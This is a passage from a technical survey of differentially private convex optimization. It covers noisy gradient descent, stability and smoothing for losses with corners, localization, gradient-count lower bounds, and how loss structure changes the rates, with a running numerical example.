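The privacy proof applies only to the exact minimiser, but numerical solvers stop at an approximate one. Bassily and colleagues therefore add a second, smaller amount of noise to the solver's output. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, avoid this second addition for regularised generalized linear models with a sufficiently smooth loss, again including logistic regression. They draw the noise once, run ordinary gradient descent from a fixed starting point, and release the final model. After enough steps, different noise vectors within a large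 ball lead to different final models, so one can still recover the noise from the model. The correction for stopping early shrinks geometrically with the number of steps.

Their numerical example has a million records, 10,000 parameters and a logistic loss. After 1,500 steps the model satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. With 99% probability over the random sample, its expected risk is at most 0.064 above that of any model of length 1. Almost all of that 0.064 comes from the bound on sampling error, and the privacy noise contributes about 0.0001.

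The October 2026 result gives a guarantee for the model that plain gradient descent produces. Its rate has the same sampling and privacy terms as before. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about n^1.5 gradients, compared with about n for the version that adds noise a second time. Privacy depends on the fixed starting point. Watkins and Arora give an example in which starting from a multiple of the noise vector cancels the noise exactly and destroys the privacy guarantee.

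### The 2019 algorithm, line by line

Noisy gradient descent adds noise at every step and does not need the rank condition. The 2014 version draws one record per step and takes n² steps, which would be a trillion in the running example. Bassily and colleagues use batches and far fewer steps. Writing b for the batch size, because m already stands for the records per holder, their algorithm is:

1. Set the number of steps to T = min(n/8, ε²n²/(32d ln(1/δ))) and the step size to η = D/(L√T).
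2. Set the noise variance to σ² = 8TL² ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²) and the batch size to b = max(n√(ε/(4T)), 1).
3. Start at any point w₀ in W.
4. At step t, draw b records at random with replacement, average their gradients at wₜ, and add independent normal noise with variance σ² to every coordinate.
5. Move from wₜ by η times the noisy gradient, in the opposite direction, and project the result onto W to get wₜ₊₁.
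6. After T steps, release the average of w₁, …, w_T.

Bassily and colleagues use the radius of W in the step size where this version has D, which affects only the constants.

In the running example, n/8 is 125,000 and the other limit on T is about 1.1 million, so the algorithm takes 125,000 steps. The batch size is about 1,400, the step size is 0.0028, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.0053. The noise vector is typically 0.17 long, while a gradient can be as long as 1.

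**Noise variance.** Up to a small correction, σ² is the variance the Gaussian mechanism requires to release the full gradient privately T times, given that the full gradient has sensitivity 2L/n. A batch's average gradient is more sensitive, but random sampling compensates. The privacy guarantee would hold even if the algorithm published every wₜ.

**Batch size.** Sampling compensates in this way only if the noise can hide a single record's effect on its batch. With 1,400 records in a batch, replacing a record that appears once shifts the average gradient by at most 0.0014, and the noise in each coordinate is almost four times as large. With one record per batch, the shift could be 2, about 380 times the noise. An observer could then recognise the record whenever the algorithm used it, and using it rarely would not be enough to protect it. The proof relies on a privacy theorem by Abadi and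 colleagues, and the chosen batch size satisfies the theorem's condition.

**Number of steps.** The algorithm draws about 177 million records, so it uses each of the million records about 177 times. Without privacy, one pass is enough because every gradient comes from a fresh record, so descent works on the population risk directly and overfitting is not an issue. Bassily and colleagues found a single pass of noisy gradient descent too inaccurate because of the noise added at each step. Several passes reduce the error, but they reuse records, so the analysis must bound the overfitting separately.

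**Averaging.** The individual models wₜ keep moving because of the noise and the random batches. By convexity, the risk of their average is at most the average of their risks, which the proof bounds.

### Optimization error, noise and stability

The proof adds up the error from stopping after T steps, the error from the noise, and the gap between empirical and population risk.

Let w* be the minimiser of F̂ and gₜ the noisy gradient at step t. Projection onto W cannot increase the distance to w*, so

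‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − w*⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

On average, gₜ equals the gradient of F̂ at wₜ, because the noise has mean zero and the batch is a random sample. By convexity, the expected inner product is therefore at least the expected value of F̂(wₜ) − F̂(w*). The expected squared length of gₜ is at most L² + dσ². When we add the inequalities for all T steps, the intermediate distances cancel and only the initial one remains, which is at most D². Dividing by 2ηT gives

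excess empirical risk ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + ηdσ²/2.

The last term is the cost of the noise. The others would be present in ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

The stability bound comes from comparing two runs of the algorithm on neighbouring datasets, with the same random choices of record positions and the same noise. Both runs start at the same point. If the loss is smooth enough, a gradient step on identical records never moves the two models farther apart, so they can separate only when the batch contains the record in which the datasets differ. If that record appears r times in the batch, the distance grows by at most 2ηLr/b. Since r is b/n on average, the expected growth is at most 2ηL/n per step.

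After t steps the two models are therefore at most 2ηLt/n apart in expectation, and their averages over all T steps are about ηLT/n apart. The slope of the loss is at most L, so the algorithm is uniformly stable with

α = L²ηT/n.

The noise does not affect this bound because both runs receive the same noise. Hardt and colleagues proved the corresponding result for stochastic gradient descent without added noise. In the running example α is 0.00035, whereas the general argument from differential privacy gives no useful bound at ε = 1.

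Some growth in overfitting with ηT is unavoidable. Burla and Livni constructed convex losses on the ball of radius 1, with L = 1 and d = 6n, for which plain gradient descent overfits by at least order √(ηT/n^1.5) once ηT exceeds √n. The algorithm of Bassily and colleagues stays below that threshold. In the running example, its ηT is 354, while √n is 1,000.

### Balancing the steps

The minimum of F̂ is on average no higher than the minimum of F, because the minimiser of F̂ can adapt to the sample. The excess risk is therefore at most the excess empirical risk plus α:

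excess risk ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + ηdσ²/2 + L²ηT/n.

For a fixed T, a larger step size reduces the first term and increases the rest. The choice η = D/(L√T) makes the first two terms equal. Inserting it, along with the formula for σ², gives

LD · (1/√T + 4√T · d ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²) + √T/n).

More steps reduce the optimization error but allow more noise and overfitting. The table shows this trade-off in the running example, with the step size, noise and batch size adjusted for each number of steps T.

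| Steps T | Optimization error | Noise | Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 125,000 | 0.0028 | 0.00004 | 0.00035 | 0.0032 |
| 900,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0021 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The total is smallest when 1/T = 1/n + 4d ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²), and it is then at most

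2LD · (1/√n + 2√(d ln(1/δ))/(εn)).

This is the optimal rate up to a constant. Balancing optimization against stability gives the sampling term, and balancing it against noise gives the privacy term. If the domain is a ball, starting at its centre and using the radius in place of D would halve every error in the table.

Bassily and colleagues take somewhat fewer steps than would minimise this formula, which worsens the bound by only a constant factor. Their limit T ≤ n/8 keeps the stability term below LD/√(8n). The other limit keeps the typical length of the noise vector at or below L/2, and is the stricter of the two when there are many parameters. With a million parameters instead of 1,000, the algorithm would take only about 1,100 steps, with batches of about 15,000 records.

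### Losses with sharp corners

The stability argument relied on the assumption that a gradient step never moves two models further apart. Hardt and colleagues show that this holds for convex β-smooth losses, whose gradients satisfy ‖∇f(w) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖, as long as η ≤ 2/β. For the one-dimensional loss βw²/2, a gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηβ, so it cannot increase distances if ηβ ≤ 2. The loss |w| has a corner at zero, so a step can increase the distance. For example, two models at 0.0001 and −0.0001 would each take a step of length 0.0028 across zero and end up 0.0055 apart.

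With the step size above, the condition becomes β ≤ 2L√T/D, which is about 707 in the running example. Logistic regression easily meets it with β = 1/4, but support vector machines and medians do not meet it for any β because their losses have corners. According to Burla and Livni, the best upper bound on overfitting for such losses has an extra term of order η√T, and other work has shown that this term is unavoidable. For η = D/(L√T), this term is as large as the whole range of the excess risk.

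Bassily and colleagues get around this by replacing each record's loss with a smooth approximation called the Moreau envelope:

f_β(w) = min over v in W of f(v) + (β/2)‖w − v‖².

The envelope of |w| is βw²/2 for |w| ≤ 1/β and |w| − 1/(2β) elsewhere, so a small parabola replaces the corner. In general the envelope is convex and β-smooth, its slope is at most 2L, and it lies below f by at most L²/(2β). A larger β gives a closer approximation but requires smaller steps.

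Both requirements can be met because the permitted β grows with n. In the running example, with a ball of diameter 1, Bassily and colleagues' choice gives β = 500. The approximation error is then at most 0.001, which is no larger than the sampling term. The excess risk for losses with corners therefore has the same optimal rate, but the constant in the theorem rises from 10 to 24, and the bound for the running example rises from 0.005 to 0.012.

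The algorithm needs only the envelope's gradient, β(w − v*), where v* is the minimising v in the definition. Finding v* means solving a small convex problem for each record in each batch. An approximate solution is enough, because the privacy, accuracy and stability bounds barely change if the error in each gradient is at most L/n.

With ordinary gradient descent as the inner solver, however, Bassily and colleagues' procedure needs about n²T²b gradient evaluations, or roughly 10²⁵ in the running example. This is polynomial, but far more than any computer could perform. They left open whether an algorithm could attain the optimal rate for general convex losses with close to n gradient evaluations.

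## How many gradient computations private training needs

Without privacy, one pass over the data reaches the sampling error LD/√n, so n gradients are enough. The 2019 algorithm attains the optimal private error, but in the running example it computes about 177 million gradients for a million records, and for non-smooth losses it needs too much computation to be practical. The smoothness of the loss mainly determines whether privacy must increase computing time as well as reduce accuracy.

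For smooth losses, Feldman and colleagues found in 2020 that n gradients suffice for the optimal rate. They gave two algorithms that achieve this, both using each record at most once. One runs noisy gradient descent with growing batches. The other, localization, trains in phases and adds noise to the model only between them.

### Growing batches

The privacy proof for the 2019 algorithm would hold even if every intermediate model were public. An analyst who publishes only the final model can use fewer gradient computations.

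Suppose two neighbouring datasets differ in one record, and noisy gradient descent uses that record once, in a batch of b records. The record can push the two resulting models apart by at most 2ηL/b. If the loss function is smooth enough, later steps don't widen this gap, and each adds fresh noise, so the noise can hide the gap gradually. With s steps left, counting the one that uses the record, each step has to hide only 1/s of the gap. The privacy loss ρ of each step is then 1/s² of what it would be if one step hid the whole gap, and the total over s steps is 1/s of that amount. The record is as well protected as if its own step had used √s times as much noise. This is called privacy amplification by iteration.

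Early records benefit greatly, while a record in the last batch has only the noise of its own step. Feldman and colleagues compensate by making later batches larger, since a record has less influence on the average of a larger batch. Write κ for the ratio of noise to sensitivity that the Gaussian mechanism requires. It is of order √ln(1/δ)/ε, and 7.6 in the running example. With noise of standard deviation L/√d in each coordinate, the batch with s steps left needs

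b = 2κ√(d/s)

records, rounded up. A million records then last for about 620,000 steps. Nearly 400,000 of these steps use a single record, and the last one uses 479.

The guarantee covers the final model but not the average of all the models, which the 2019 algorithm releases. Feldman and colleagues describe a process that keeps its starting value for k steps, adding a little noise at each one, and then resets to zero plus noise at every later step. The average depends on the starting value even though the final value does not. With a million steps, k = 100 and noise of standard deviation 0.001 per step, changing the starting value by 1 shifts the average by more than 80 times the standard deviation of the average's noise. Feldman and colleagues therefore release the final model, and they shrink the step size during the run on a schedule that keeps this model's error within a constant factor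 of optimal.

Hiding the intermediate models helps only for some losses. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) extends the benefit to some losses that are neither convex nor smooth, but their gradients must still be Hölder continuous, which excludes losses with corners.

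### Localization

The second method runs ordinary gradient descent on half of the records, adds noise to the result, and starts again from there with half of the remaining records and a smaller step size. Apart from slightly different constants, the algorithm of Feldman and colleagues is:

1. Set η = (D/L) · min(4/√n, 1/(2κ√d)) and start at any point w₀ in W.
2. In phase i, take nᵢ = n/2ⁱ records that no earlier phase has used, and set the step size to ηᵢ = η/4ⁱ.
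3. Starting at wᵢ₋₁, run gradient descent without noise, one record per step, and let w̄ᵢ be the average of the models.
4. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation 2κLηᵢ to each coordinate of w̄ᵢ. Call the result wᵢ.
5. After about log₂ n phases, release the last wᵢ.

Replacing one record changes one step in one phase. This shifts the model by at most 2Lηᵢ, and with a smooth loss the later steps of the phase cannot increase the difference. The sensitivity of w̄ᵢ is therefore at most 2Lηᵢ, and step 4 adds exactly the noise that the Gaussian mechanism requires. Later phases use other records and start from a model that is already private, so each phase can use the full privacy budget.

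In the running example there are 20 phases and η is about 0.0021. After the first phase the noise vector is typically 0.25 long, a quarter of the diameter of W. Releasing this model could raise the risk by as much as 0.25. As a starting point for the next phase it does much less harm, because gradient descent can recover from a poor start. If ξᵢ₋₁ is the noise added at the end of phase i − 1, the standard analysis of gradient descent gives, in expectation,

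F(w̄ᵢ) − F(w̄ᵢ₋₁) ≤ ‖ξᵢ₋₁‖²/(2ηᵢnᵢ) + ηᵢL²/2.

For the first phase, w̄₀ stands for the best model and ‖ξ₀‖ for the initial distance from it, which is at most D. From each phase to the next, the squared length of the noise falls by a factor of 16 and ηᵢnᵢ by a factor of 8. The first term on the right therefore halves, and the second falls to a quarter. Adding up all the phases bounds the excess risk by

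8D²/(ηn) + ηL²/6,

plus the effect of the last noise vector, which is about 10⁻¹² long. With the chosen η, this is the optimal rate up to a constant.

The bound is 0.0042 in the running example. The 2019 algorithm had a bound of 0.0032 but needed 177 times as many gradients. Stopping after a single phase would be much worse, even if that phase used all n records, because the noise would then enter the risk directly. It would do so through the sum D²/(2ηn) + 2κL²η√d, which is 0.031 at the best step size.

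Both methods require the loss to be β-smooth with β at most of order (L/D) · min(√n, εn/√(d ln(1/δ))), or about 1,000 in the running example. Logistic regression easily meets this condition. The privacy proofs also use convexity and smoothness, so if the loss doesn't meet these conditions, the privacy guarantee may fail along with the accuracy.

One pass is also close to the minimum. Menart and Nikolov prove that with L = D = 1, any private algorithm that trains smooth losses to an excess empirical risk of α needs at least about

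√d/(α√ln(1/δ)) + min(1/α², n)

gradients. At α = 0.001 with a million records, the second term alone is a million, and it applies without privacy too.

The first term comes from privacy and matters when there are many parameters. With 100 million parameters and a million records, the privacy term of the optimal rate is 0.053. A non-private learner could reach this error with about 360 gradients, while a private one needs at least 36,000, ignoring constants. A variant of localization that Menart and Nikolov analyse uses about a million. A smaller ε raises the lowest achievable error, but it does not change the lower bound on the number of gradients for any error α that is still achievable.

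### Counts for non-smooth losses

Both proofs require that a gradient step never increases the distance between two models, which isn't guaranteed if the loss has a corner. With growing batches, later noise would have to mask a distance that may have grown. With localization, 2Lηᵢ is no longer a valid bound on the sensitivity.

Feldman and colleagues fix localization by minimising, in each phase, the average loss plus ‖w − wᵢ₋₁‖²/(ηᵢnᵢ). The extra term works like the regulariser in output perturbation and keeps the minimiser's sensitivity at or below 2Lηᵢ, even if the loss has corners. The solver's error is again a problem because it could differ between neighbouring datasets. To keep this error below Lηᵢ, the solver must bring the objective within L²ηᵢ/nᵢ of its minimum. In the first phase of the running example, this is about 10⁻⁹, whereas the sampling error is 0.001. Reaching this precision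 takes on the order of n² gradients, or 10¹² in the example.

In 2021 two groups independently disproved other researchers' conjecture that n² gradients were necessary. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization: Optimal Rates in ℓ₁ Geometry* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) keeps the phases but runs a noisy, private solver inside each one. The solver's noise provides the privacy, so the solution only has to be accurate enough to bring the next phase closer to a good model. With batches of b records, the solver takes n²/b² steps and computes n²/b gradients, and the batches add an error of order b/n. The batch size can grow until this error matches the optimal rate, at b = √n or b = √d/ε, whichever is larger. The gradient count is therefore min(n^1.5, εn²/√d), up to logarithmic factors.

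Kulkarni, Lee and Liu (2021), in *Private Non-smooth ERM and SCO in Subquadratic Steps*, smooth the loss by averaging it over a small ball of radius r around w. The smoothed loss differs from the original by at most Lr and is β-smooth, with β of order L√d/r. The gradient at one random point in the ball is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed gradient, so this method avoids the inner problem that the Moreau envelope requires solving. Smoothness also allows an accelerated method, which takes fewer steps, and larger batches reduce the noise at each step.

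Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2023), in *ReSQueing Parallel and Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, also average the loss over nearby points, with Gaussian weights. They optimise within one small ball at a time and reweight gradients computed at random points to estimate the smoothed gradient elsewhere in the ball. Up to logarithmic factors, they need

min(n, ε²n²/d) + min((nd)^(2/3)/ε, ε^(1/3)n^(4/3))

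gradients. The table compares the three counts for ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column evaluates the lowest count for a million records.

| Parameters d | Asi and colleagues | Kulkarni and colleagues | Carmon and colleagues | Lowest count for n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to √n | n^(3/2) | n^(5/4)d^(1/8) | n | 10⁶ at d = 10³ |
| √n to n | n^(3/2) | n^(5/4)d^(1/8) | (nd)^(2/3) | 2 × 10⁷ at d = 10⁵ |
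| n to n^(4/3) | n²/√d | n^(3/2)/d^(1/8) | n^(4/3) | 10⁸ at d = 10⁷ |
| n^(4/3) to n² | n²/√d | n^(3/2)/d^(1/8) | n^(4/3) | 10⁷ at d = 10¹⁰ |

The method of Carmon and colleagues is the first for non-smooth losses to need a number of gradient computations nearly linear in n, but only when n is at least about d²/ε³. The running example is exactly at this threshold. For it, the method needs about a million gradient computations, compared with 75 million for the method of Kulkarni and colleagues and a billion for that of Asi and colleagues.

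This advantage is only asymptotic. The error bound of Carmon and colleagues multiplies the privacy term by ln n · ln(n/δ)^1.5, which is about 3,700 in the running example. This raises the term from 0.00017 to 0.6, while the largest possible excess risk is 1. The two methods from 2021 need asymptotically more gradient computations, but they attain the optimal rate or come within much smaller factors of it.

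### When the optimizer receives only private messages

Noisy gradient descent uses the data only through noisy averages of gradients. Menart and Nikolov ask how many gradients any such method must compute. In their model, the optimizer chooses a batch of records and points in W, and an intermediary, called a private proxy oracle, computes the gradients and returns a message. The message can take any form but must be private with respect to the batch. In the simplest case, it must hide each gradient about as well as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 times the sensitivity would. Localization falls outside the model because its optimizer uses exact gradients inside each phase.

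With L = D = 1 and d at least of order 1/α², they prove that reaching excess risk α on non-smooth losses takes at least about

min{√d/α², d/log(1/α)}

gradients. Without privacy, and with this many parameters, about 1/α² are enough.

The proof hides roughly 1/α² random perpendicular unit vectors X₁, X₂, … in the loss

f(w) = max{ |⟨w, X₁⟩ − cα|, |⟨w, X₂⟩ − cα|, …, 2‖w_V‖ },

where c is a constant and w_V is the component of w in a random subspace V of dimension d/2, perpendicular to all the hidden vectors. Every record has this same loss. The best model, cα(X₁ + X₂ + …), has a loss of zero, and any accurate model must have an inner product close to cα with every Xₖ. The gradient at a point comes from the largest term there, so it exposes at most one hidden vector.

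The term for V penalises models that achieve the right inner products by adding large components in unrelated directions. An optimizer with access to V could avoid the penalty, but learning V takes on the order of d queries. With fewer queries, an accurate model must contain on the order of d bits of information about each Xₖ.

Suppose that s of the gradients in a batch expose the same Xₖ. A privacy guarantee for a single gradient is weaker for s identical ones, so the message can carry about s² bits about Xₖ, up to a maximum of order d. Collecting d bits therefore takes at least about √d gradients, and reaching this minimum requires putting them all in one batch. Repeating this for 1/α² hidden vectors takes about √d/α² gradients in total. If a batch can hold at most b gradients, with b below √d, each vector takes about d/b gradients and the total rises to about d/(bα²).

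The minimum includes the second term, d/log(1/α), because the argument fails once the optimizer has queried about that many different points. Noisy gradient descent queries only one point per step, however large the batch, so it can compute more gradients before reaching this limit.

For 100 million parameters and α = 0.053, the bound is about 3.6 million gradients, compared with 360 without privacy. Noisy gradient descent with batches of 100 would need about 360 million. Menart and Nikolov show that noisy gradient descent with well-chosen settings matches the bound up to logarithmic factors when d is at least about 1/α⁴. In the 2026 conference version, they conclude that noisy gradient descent is optimal in high dimensions among methods of this kind.

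For d between 1/α² and 1/α⁴, the lower bound is only about d, and the best known algorithms need more. The theorem does not apply when d is below 1/α², as in the running example. It also does not cover algorithms that compute with raw gradients and add noise only to what they release, including localization and the method of Carmon and colleagues. For these algorithms, it is not known whether n gradients are enough for non-smooth losses in every dimension. Menart and Nikolov describe the known running times as "a complex patchwork". In the separate setting where the guarantee covers everything a person contributed, Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reach the optimal rate in nearly linear time in *Nearly Linear-Time User-Level DP-SCO with Optimal Rates*.

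Methods based on private messages are the most common in practice, despite the extra computation. Menart and Nikolov point out that these methods can preserve privacy even when the loss turns out not to be convex or smooth. They also suit settings where the intermediate models are public or the party running the optimization is not trusted with raw gradients.

### Fewer sequential steps

Training time depends on how many gradients must be computed one after another, not just on the total. Computers can compute all the gradients in a batch in parallel, but each step has to wait for the previous one. In the running example, localization computes a million gradients, nearly all of them one after another.

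*Optimal Rates for O(1)-Smooth DP-SCO* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and Thakurta, 2024) reduces the number of steps to √n, with batches of √n records. Its algorithm makes one pass over the data, computes two gradients per record and attains the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. If the minimiser of the population risk over all parameter vectors lies inside W, about n^(1/4) steps are enough. The table gives figures for the running example. Its last two rows omit constants and logarithmic factors.

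| Method for smooth losses | Gradients | Sequential steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient descent, 2019 | 177 million | 125,000 |
| Growing batches | 1 million | 620,000 |
| Localization | 1 million | 1 million |
| Choquette-Choo and colleagues | 2 million | 1,000 |
| The same, minimiser inside W | 2 million | 32 |

Choquette-Choo and colleagues' algorithm combines Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which needs fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent on smooth losses, with a way of estimating gradients that is less affected by any one record. At each step it computes a new batch's gradients at both the current and the previous model, and uses the difference to update a running estimate. When the loss is smooth and consecutive models are close together, the difference is small, so one record has little influence on it and less noise is needed. Because the running estimate is a sum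 of these differences, independent noise on each would accumulate. The algorithm instead uses correlated noise, designed for releasing running totals, which keeps the error in every total low.

The result requires a stronger smoothness assumption than localization does, with β of order L/D instead of (L/D)√n. But clipping, which limits the length of each gradient, makes the algorithm private for any loss, convex or not. The accuracy guarantee still requires a convex loss.

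Choquette-Choo and colleagues believe that n^(1/4) steps is the minimum. A classical theorem shows that methods that query only combinations of the gradients they have already received cannot guarantee an error below order 1/T² after T steps on smooth convex losses. Reaching an error of 1/√n therefore takes them n^(1/4) steps. The theorem does not cover private algorithms, because they add noise, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues do not know how to extend it. They also do not know of any single-pass algorithm that attains the optimal rate for non-smooth losses. Their own approach is unlikely to provide one, because two very close models can have very different gradients on either side of a corner in the loss.

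## How assumptions about the loss and the data change the cost

The central rate, LD(1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn)), covers every convex loss with slope at most L. Many problems have more structure, and privacy can then add much less error. Others have no finite L, so the rate does not bound their error. Below, u = √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn) denotes the privacy term and s = 1/√n + u the whole rate, both with L = D = 1. In the running example, u is 0.00017 and s is 0.0012.

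### Curvature and growth around the minimum

A loss is λ-strongly convex if it curves upward at a rate of at least λ in every direction. Su, Hu and Wang (2024), in *Faster Rates of Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, cite the optimal rate for such losses, which Feldman and colleagues established in 2020:

(L²/λ) · (1/n + d ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²)).

With λ = 1, this is 0.000001 in the running example, about a thousandth of the central rate. Each term is the square of the corresponding term in the central rate, so the crossover is still at 36,000 parameters.

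The improvement arises because a model with low risk must now lie close to the best one. Suppose, more generally, that

F(w) − F(w*) ≥ λ‖w − w*‖^θ,

where w* is the minimiser nearest to w. Strong convexity implies this condition with θ = 2, apart from a factor of 2 in λ, and a larger θ allows a flatter minimum. On a set of diameter R, the central rate gives an excess risk of LRs, which places the model within (LRs/λ)^(1/θ) of a minimiser. If this distance is well below R, the learner can start again inside a smaller ball with fresh records. The balls stop shrinking when R^(θ−1) is about Ls/λ, and the excess risk is then of order

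(Ls)^(θ/(θ−1)) / λ^(1/(θ−1)).

For a million records, the first algorithm of Su and colleagues has seven such stages. With θ = 4 and λ = 1, the formula gives 0.00012 in the running example. As θ grows, the exponent falls towards 1 and the rate approaches the central one.

*Adapting to Function Difficulty and Growth Conditions in Private Optimization* (Asi, Levy and Duchi, 2021) obtains the exponent θ/(θ−1) for the privacy term with an algorithm that does not require θ as an input, and proves matching lower bounds. Su and colleagues object that this algorithm relies on exact solutions to a series of optimization problems. Their own methods are more practical but require either θ or a lower bound on it.

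Strong convexity fails easily, for example when a hospital's data contain the same laboratory result twice. Raising one of the two weights and lowering the other by the same amount then leaves every prediction unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. The growth condition can still hold, because it depends on the distance to the nearest minimiser. Even the linear loss −⟨w, x⟩, which has no curvature, satisfies it on the ball of radius 1, with θ = 2 and λ = ‖μ‖/2, where μ is the population mean. In the worst-case distributions ‖μ‖ is of order s, so s²/λ is also of order s and the advantage disappears.

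Adding a regulariser makes any convex loss strongly convex, but it also adds an error of order λD², which cancels the gain because the sum L²s²/λ + λD² is at least 2LDs for every λ.

If the loss is also smooth and non-negative and the best model has almost zero risk, Su and colleagues reduce the sampling term from 1/n to n^(−τ), for any chosen τ > 1, once n is large enough. The privacy term does not change, so it can become the main source of error even in a small model.

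### Pure privacy

Setting δ = 0 excludes even very rare failures. The rate for general convex losses becomes

LD · (1/√n + d/(εn)).

Under pure ε-differential privacy, the privacy term grows with d instead of √d. Gaussian noise cannot provide this guarantee because its privacy loss is unbounded. Noise b with density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/Δ) can, since a shift of length at most Δ changes the density by at most a factor of e^ε. However, this noise is longer than Gaussian noise, with a typical length of about dΔ/ε. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows like r^(d−1), so the probability density of the noise's length is proportional to r^(d−1)·exp(−εr/Δ), which peaks at r = (d − 1)Δ/ε.

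A packing argument shows that no other kind of noise would do much better. In d dimensions there are about e^(cd) well-separated directions, for some constant c. Each direction is assigned a dataset in which j records point that way and the other n − j records are the same in every dataset. Suppose a private algorithm finds the right direction with probability at least 1/2 on every dataset. Any two datasets differ in j records, so on any one of them the algorithm must output each of the other directions with probability at least ½e^(−εj). These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so j must be at least about cd/ε. Fewer records than this can shift the mean by an amount of order d/(εn) without the algorithm reliably finding the direction of the shift. With a positive δ, the argument no longer works once j exceeds about ln(1/δ)/ε.

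In the running example, moving from approximate to pure privacy raises the privacy term from 0.00017 to 0.001, the same size as the sampling term. The privacy term now exceeds the sampling term above d = ε√n, or 1,000 parameters, instead of above 36,000. Ignoring constants, pure privacy adds no error over approximate privacy for models with up to 27 parameters, because d is then smaller than √(d ln(1/δ)).

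The choice of algorithm matters more than before, because the privacy budgets of successive steps add up. Noisy gradient descent with 125,000 steps would need far too much noise. Localization uses each record in only one phase, so the only changes it needs are a different noise distribution and a smaller step size.

### Parameters with a bounded sum of absolute values

Sparse regression methods such as LASSO limit the ℓ₁ norm of the parameters, |w₁| + … + |w_d|. Let D be the diameter of the set in this norm and let L bound every coordinate of the gradient. In their 2021 paper on ℓ₁ geometry, Feldman and colleagues prove that the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, is

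LD · (√(ln d/n) + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn)).

A gradient whose coordinates are all of size L has length L√d, so the central rate would be √d times larger, or 0.037 in the running example, while the ℓ₁ formula gives 0.0028. The algorithm's proven bound multiplies the privacy term by a further (ln d)^1.5, about 18.

Gradients that are √d times longer require √d times as much noise in each coordinate. But when the parameters have a bounded ℓ₁ norm, the error depends on the noise's largest coordinate rather than its length. The length is about √d times the size of a typical coordinate, while the largest coordinate is only about √(ln d) times that size, so this nearly cancels the effect of the extra noise. This works only if the noise is added to the gradients, because noise added directly to the finished model, as in the usual form of localization, has an ℓ₁ norm that grows in proportion to d.

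Over the ℓ₁ ball, smooth losses allow a privacy term of (ln d/(εn))^(2/3), again up to logarithmic factors. The ball has only 2d corners, and each step of a Frank–Wolfe algorithm moves towards the corner with the best score under the current gradient. Adding noise to each score and picking the corner with the best noisy score makes this choice private. The largest of the 2d noise values grows only like ln d. With a million parameters, the privacy term falls from 0.0053 to about 0.0006, but with 1,000 parameters the general formula still gives a smaller term. Smoothness gives no such improvement for sets with bounded Euclidean diameter.

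The ℓ₁ assumption fits poorly when the best model gives similar weight to all features. A vector with 1,000 equal entries and Euclidean length 1 has an ℓ₁ norm of about 32, so D must be at least that large.

### When the number of parameters drops out

In a generalized linear model, such as logistic regression, each gradient is a multiple of the record's feature vector. If the feature vectors span only r dimensions, all gradients lie in that r-dimensional space. The noise added for privacy still moves the parameter vector w in every direction, but movement perpendicular to all the feature vectors changes no prediction.

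Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, use this in the standard analysis of noisy gradient descent. They measure distances to w* only within the space of the features, which replaces the noise term dσ² by rσ². Arora, Bassily and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited*, proved that the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, is

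L‖w*‖ · (1/√n + min{1/√(εn), √r/(εn)})

for features of length at most 1. Here ‖w*‖ takes the place of the diameter. If we leave out the dependence on δ and set ‖w*‖ = 1, a model with 100 million parameters and a million records has a privacy term of 0.01 under the central rate and at most 0.001 under this one.

One algorithm compresses the feature vectors with a random matrix that approximately preserves inner products. It then trains privately in about εn dimensions and maps the result back to the original space.

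The result requires the parameters to be unconstrained. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) notes that the lower bounds for constrained problems depend on d even if the gradients span few dimensions. The linear loss used in those lower bounds is itself a generalized linear model. Without a constraint, it has no minimum, because a longer w always lowers the risk, so it no longer works as a hard example. With a constraint, projecting w back onto a ball after each step shortens the useful part of w along with the accumulated noise.

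For the squared loss with bounded features and labels, Arora and colleagues obtain a privacy term of ‖w*‖² · min{1/(εn)^(2/3), √d/(εn)}. The bounds are essential because they limit the length of the gradients. If the bounds and ‖w*‖ all equal 1, the privacy term in the running example stops growing at about 10,000 parameters and never exceeds 0.0001, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### When no finite slope bound exists

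For linear regression with the squared loss ½(⟨w, a⟩ − y)², the gradient is (⟨w, a⟩ − y)a. Its length grows with the square of the feature vector's length. A normally distributed feature can be arbitrarily large, so the Lipschitz constant L is infinite.

Truncating the data distribution at a very large value still leaves the worst-case Lipschitz parameter L very large. In *Private Stochastic Optimization with Large Worst-Case Lipschitz Parameter*, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2022) give an example with one feature and one label, each with variance at most 1 and values between −10¹⁰ and 10¹⁰. L is at least 10²⁰ in this example, although typical gradients are small.

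Work on heavy-tailed data therefore assumes a bound on the k-th moment of the gradient instead:

E[max over w in W of ‖∇f(w, x)‖^k] ≤ G_k^k, for some k ≥ 2.

A larger k is a stronger assumption, and G_k approaches L as k goes to infinity. In Lowy and Razaviyayn's example, G₂ is at most 5, G₄ is at most 8 and G₈ is at most 14.

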